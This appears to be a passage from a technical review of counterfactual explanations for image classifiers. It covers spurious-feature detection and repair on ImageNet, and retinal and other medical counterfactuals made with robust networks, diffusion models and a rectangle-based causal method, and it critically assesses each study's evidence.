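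f_k(x) = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + … + constant

One direction might mainly track the bird's plumage and another the feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. To see what a direction represents, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image and search within an l_2 distance of 30 for the image that maximizes α_l. This works like the VCE search within a fixed distance, except that it maximizes one part of a logit instead of the target confidence, and it needs a robust network for the same reason. For one hummingbird direction, the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird.

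For each class, they made such pictures for the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten pictures that gave the highest confidence in the class. A machine-learning researcher looked at each picture, the five training images with the largest α_l, and heat maps for all six. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly missed the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked the candidates, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

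Neuhaus and colleagues then collected photographs from the web that show only the spurious feature, and found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers often made the same mistakes. Some labelled a bee on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They report that most of the features affect a wide range of classifiers, but not every feature affects every classifier. The watermark was therefore not an isolated case, but each new classifier still has to be tested separately. There may also be more spurious features than they found, because the procedure covers only ten directions per class and can't show faint patterns that a robust network ignores.

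The same split of the logit suggests a repair, called SpuFix, which removes the positive contributions of the spurious directions:

f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the spurious directions of class k

Suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder has a logit of 12 for "hummingbird", 5 of which comes from the feeder, and a logit of 9 for "bee". SpuFix lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 7, so the classifier chooses "bee". To repair a different classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that classifier's features that varies most closely with α_l over the class's training images. Neither repair requires retraining or new labels, and they report a negligible effect on test accuracy.

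### Detecting flaws and correcting them

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting classifiers that rely on spurious features, using small training sets in which the spurious feature almost always accompanied the class. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistently effective method. It adds counterfactuals to the training data to break the link between the feature and the class.

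The comparison supports counterfactuals mainly as a tool for correction. Delzer and Bender describe them as a way to discover which features a classifier uses, but they used SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps, to detect groups of affected images. SpRAy performed poorly on complex features and very small groups. This is a problem for every correction method in the comparison except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, because the others require the images that contain the spurious feature to be identified. SpRAy's weakness leaves room for a better detection tool, but doesn't prove that counterfactuals are one. Bender helped to develop the winning method, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful.

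Delzer and Bender point out that ordinary test scores can hide such flaws, because the test images often contain the same spurious feature. They cite a pneumonia-detection network that relied on marks specific to each hospital instead of on the lungs. Such mistakes are a major reason for making counterfactuals of medical images.

### Combining two networks to detect eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors look for it in fundus images, photographs of the back of the eye. Typical signs include small bleeds, bulges in tiny blood vessels and yellowish deposits.

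Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, trained classifiers to separate healthy eyes from those with moderate or worse disease. They left out mild cases, about which doctors are often uncertain too. The changes in an ordinary ResNet-50's counterfactuals were only vaguely related to the diseased areas. A robust ResNet-50 gave better explanations, but was too inaccurate for clinical use. Weakening its robust training improved its accuracy at the expense of the explanations. The researchers therefore kept both networks and averaged their confidences:

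p(k|x) = ½ · [p_ordinary(k|x) + p_robust(k|x)]

The next table gives results for the Kaggle collection, which also supplied the training images, and for a separate collection, Messidor. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes. Robust accuracy is measured at an l_2 radius of 0.1.

| Measure | Ordinary | Robust | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle: accuracy | 89.5% | 78.4% | 89.7% |
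| Kaggle: balanced accuracy | 85.8% | 71.6% | 85.2% |
| Kaggle: robust accuracy | 15.2% | 66.6% | 19.4% |
| Messidor: accuracy | 89.5% | 66.1% | 87.9% |
| Messidor: balanced accuracy | 89.5% | 66.5% | 87.9% |
| Messidor: robust accuracy | 20.6% | 60.9% | 24.4% |

About 80% of the Kaggle images without mild disease show healthy eyes, so a program that labeled every eye healthy would do about as well as the robust network on plain accuracy. Yet averaging the robust network's predictions with the ordinary network's reduces accuracy very little, probably because the average favors the more confident network when the two disagree. If the ordinary network gives a healthy eye a 5% chance of disease and the robust one gives it 60%, the average is 32.5%, and the eye is still classified as healthy.

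The averaged classifier is hardly more robust than the ordinary network, so robust accuracy can't explain why its counterfactuals are better. They may be better because the average is high only when both networks are confident. Even if a faint pattern pushes the ordinary network's confidence to 1, the average can reach 0.99 only if the robust network's confidence is at least 0.98. A search for the highest average therefore also has to make changes that raise the robust network's confidence, and those tend to be visible.

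But the decision flips at an average of 0.5, which the ordinary network can almost reach alone, so the visible lesions may explain the high final confidence without explaining the flip. Using a robust network to guide a diffusion model has a similar problem, except that here the robust network is part of the classifier that doctors would use.

### Do the changes match the lesions?

To measure this, Boreiko and colleagues used 81 fundus images with outlined lesions, 40 to choose the settings and 41 for testing. They ran the search towards "diseased", marked the 4% of pixels that changed most, and divided the overlap between the marked pixels and the lesions by the total area covered by either. The average score was 0.07 for the ordinary network and 0.13 for both the robust network and the classifier that averaged the two networks. Two standard heat-map methods scored 0.15 and 0.14 on the averaged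 classifier.

The robust network nearly doubled the overlap, but counterfactuals located the lesions no better than heat maps did. The overlap was also small. If the marked area were as large as the lesions, a score of 0.13 would mean that only 23% of the marked area lay on lesions. The score may underrate counterfactuals, though, because it counts a convincing new lesion as an error if the original eye had none there.

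The images show details that the score doesn't measure. When the target was "healthy", the search tended to smooth out lesions and deposits. In one example, it left an artefact near the optic nerve unchanged, which suggests that the classifier didn't treat the artefact as a sign of disease. But the search often hid lesions by drawing new blood vessels over them, and a doctor wouldn't accept the result as a healed retina. On retinal images, unlike on ImageNet, l_1.5 changes looked cartoonish, and l_4 changes, which spread more widely, looked more natural.

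Boreiko and colleagues saw an advantage in not using an image generator, because what a generator has learned about normal retinas might hide the classifier's flaws. They gave up this advantage in their next method to get more realistic pictures.

### Realistic retinas from a diffusion model

*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) applied DVCE, with its cone projection, to a diffusion model trained on retinal images. A later version, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), added a test of whether the changes to the images make sense to ophthalmologists. The fundus classifiers and the diffusion model were trained on 92,745 screening images from 27,926 people, and the diffusion model was also trained on extra images of diseased eyes.

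The robust classifier's balanced accuracy was much closer to the ordinary one's this time, at 74.4% against 80.7%. It was trained with an l_2 radius of only 0.01, far too small to explain visible lesions. But training started from an ImageNet network that was already robust, so much of the benefit probably came from that earlier robustness.

The robust network mattered mainly for adding lesions to healthy eyes. With the ordinary classifier alone, the added lesions were hardly noticeable. With the cone projection, lesions appeared at an angle of 30° or more but not at 15° or less. Removing lesions worked even without the robust network, presumably because the diffusion model can replace them with normal retina by itself. The robust network may therefore have contributed many of the added lesions, and the diffusion model many of the repairs, so neither kind of change clearly shows what the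 ordinary classifier uses.

The balance between realism and success also depended on whether healthy eyes were being changed to "diseased" or diseased eyes to "healthy". At the chosen strength of the pull towards the original image, the change failed for only 1.4% of healthy eyes but 14% of diseased eyes. A weaker pull reduced the failures to 0% and 6%. Weakening it further removed more lesions but also altered the pattern of blood vessels, so the image no longer clearly showed the same eye.

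### Tests with ophthalmologists

In the first test, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three fundus images at a time, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds and had to pick out the generated one. They found the diffusion counterfactuals 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Ophthalmologists found the counterfactuals made by the earlier direct search 90.4% of the time, and AI researchers found them 80.6% of the time. Healthy counterfactuals were easier to spot than diseased ones, possibly because the diffusion model had smoothed the retina or left traces of lesions.

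This is strong evidence that the diffusion model makes the pictures more realistic, even though some participants co-wrote the study. But a realistic picture could still show the wrong disease, or none. So in the second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 counterfactual images showed disease requiring referral. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals.

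Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that the changes are clinically meaningful. The result shows that doctors can usually recognise the intended class, but two features of the test weaken the claim that the counterfactuals are as good as real images. With only 200 answers, the confidence interval for accuracy on counterfactuals runs from about 64% to 88%, if the figure for real images is taken as exact. The researchers also used only counterfactuals that more than five participants in the first test had mistaken for real images.

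Ilanchezian and colleagues repeated the first test with optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. This time ophthalmologists did better than chance for every class, and found 66.7% of the counterfactuals that were meant to look healthy. The method often filled a diseased cavity with normal-looking tissue but left the retina at the wrong thickness. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned texture but not thickness, because most of the diseased scans showed advanced disease. If so, the unrealistic image correctly reveals a weakness of the classifier. But the diffusion model could also have caused the error, and the image alone doesn't show which one did.

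### Limits for clinical use

The fundus method works best for early and moderate disease. When Ilanchezian and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish five stages, counterfactuals for the two most advanced stages lacked typical signs such as extensive bleeding, and the ordinary classifier's confidence in them fell below 25%. The main training set contained 46,921 images, but only about 240 from each of these two stages. The method may also work less well for patients or cameras unlike those in the training data. Hospitals would have to update the classifiers and the diffusion model as new data arrived.

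Ilanchezian and colleagues propose using the counterfactual pictures to train doctors and to show patients how good or poor control of blood sugar might affect their eyes. Training seems the more defensible use, provided an expert checks the pictures. The pictures do not show what will happen to a particular patient, because the models learned from separate images of healthy and diseased eyes, not from images of the same eyes over time. They show only what the models associate with disease. The researchers leave the study of repeated images and treatments to future work.

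They also suggest that a doctor could compare an ambiguous image with clearer counterfactuals of it. At about 1.1 minutes per picture, this would be slow for a busy clinic. It could also be risky, because a convincing lesion in a counterfactual might make a wrong diagnosis more believable. Neither of their tests measured whether counterfactuals helped doctors make better decisions, so the evidence supports using counterfactuals to study classifiers much more than to diagnose patients.

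Other medical applications have mostly used generators. Ilanchezian and colleagues cite diffusion models that turn diseased brain scans or chest X-rays into healthy ones, so that the difference between the two images marks the lesion. Another system, BioMedJourney, learns from pairs of chest X-rays of the same patient and a summary of the medical reports. This approach comes closer to showing the course of a disease, but it requires records that many hospitals don't have in a suitable form.

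### Medical counterfactuals without image synthesis

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid generators altogether, because they object to explaining one opaque model with another. They also use no robust network. Their method changes an image that the classifier considers healthy in four steps:

1. It finds the most similar image, by l_2 distance, that the classifier considers diseased.
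2. It looks up which pixels of that image were responsible for the decision. A tool called ReX has worked this out beforehand by covering parts of the image and checking whether the decision changes.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of those pixels, and moves the values inside step by step towards the values found in the diseased image.
4. If the decision doesn't change within a set distance, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the decision changes, it smooths the edges.

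Kelly and colleagues don't discuss why this should avoid adversarial noise. One likely reason is that the search has few options. With 5 rectangles and 200 pixel values, it would try at most about 1,000 images, whereas a gradient search can adjust every pixel separately to change the classifier's output. But the method transfers only the pixel values and not their arrangement, so it may produce a patch as bright as a tumour but without a tumour's shape. If such a patch flips the decision, the classifier may have a flaw or may just be reacting to an unnatural rectangle.

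They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative, and compared it with a diffusion method and a generator trained against a second network. The better version of their method flipped the classifiers' decisions on 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin pictures while staying fairly close to the originals. The other two methods needed much larger changes, and on skin pictures they flipped more decisions than it did only when the results were allowed to differ greatly from the originals. Some of the diffusion method's pictures showed an entirely different brain or lesion, and in others the changes weren't confined to one area.

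This comparison favours small changes, which the method aims to make, and doesn't measure whether they look like disease. Kelly and colleagues consider clinical realism unnecessary for checking a classifier, since an auditor wants to find harmless-looking changes that trigger a "tumour" prediction. In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and a small local change switched its prediction to "tumour". A user can also choose the region to test whether changing one particular structure is enough to change the prediction.

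The retinal diffusion method and this one therefore suit different users. A teacher showing students what early retinopathy looks like needs realistic lesions, and it matters little which network contributed them. For an engineer who wants to know why a classifier missed a tumour, a change that depends only on that classifier is better, even if it looks crude. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find their pictures useful for this purpose.
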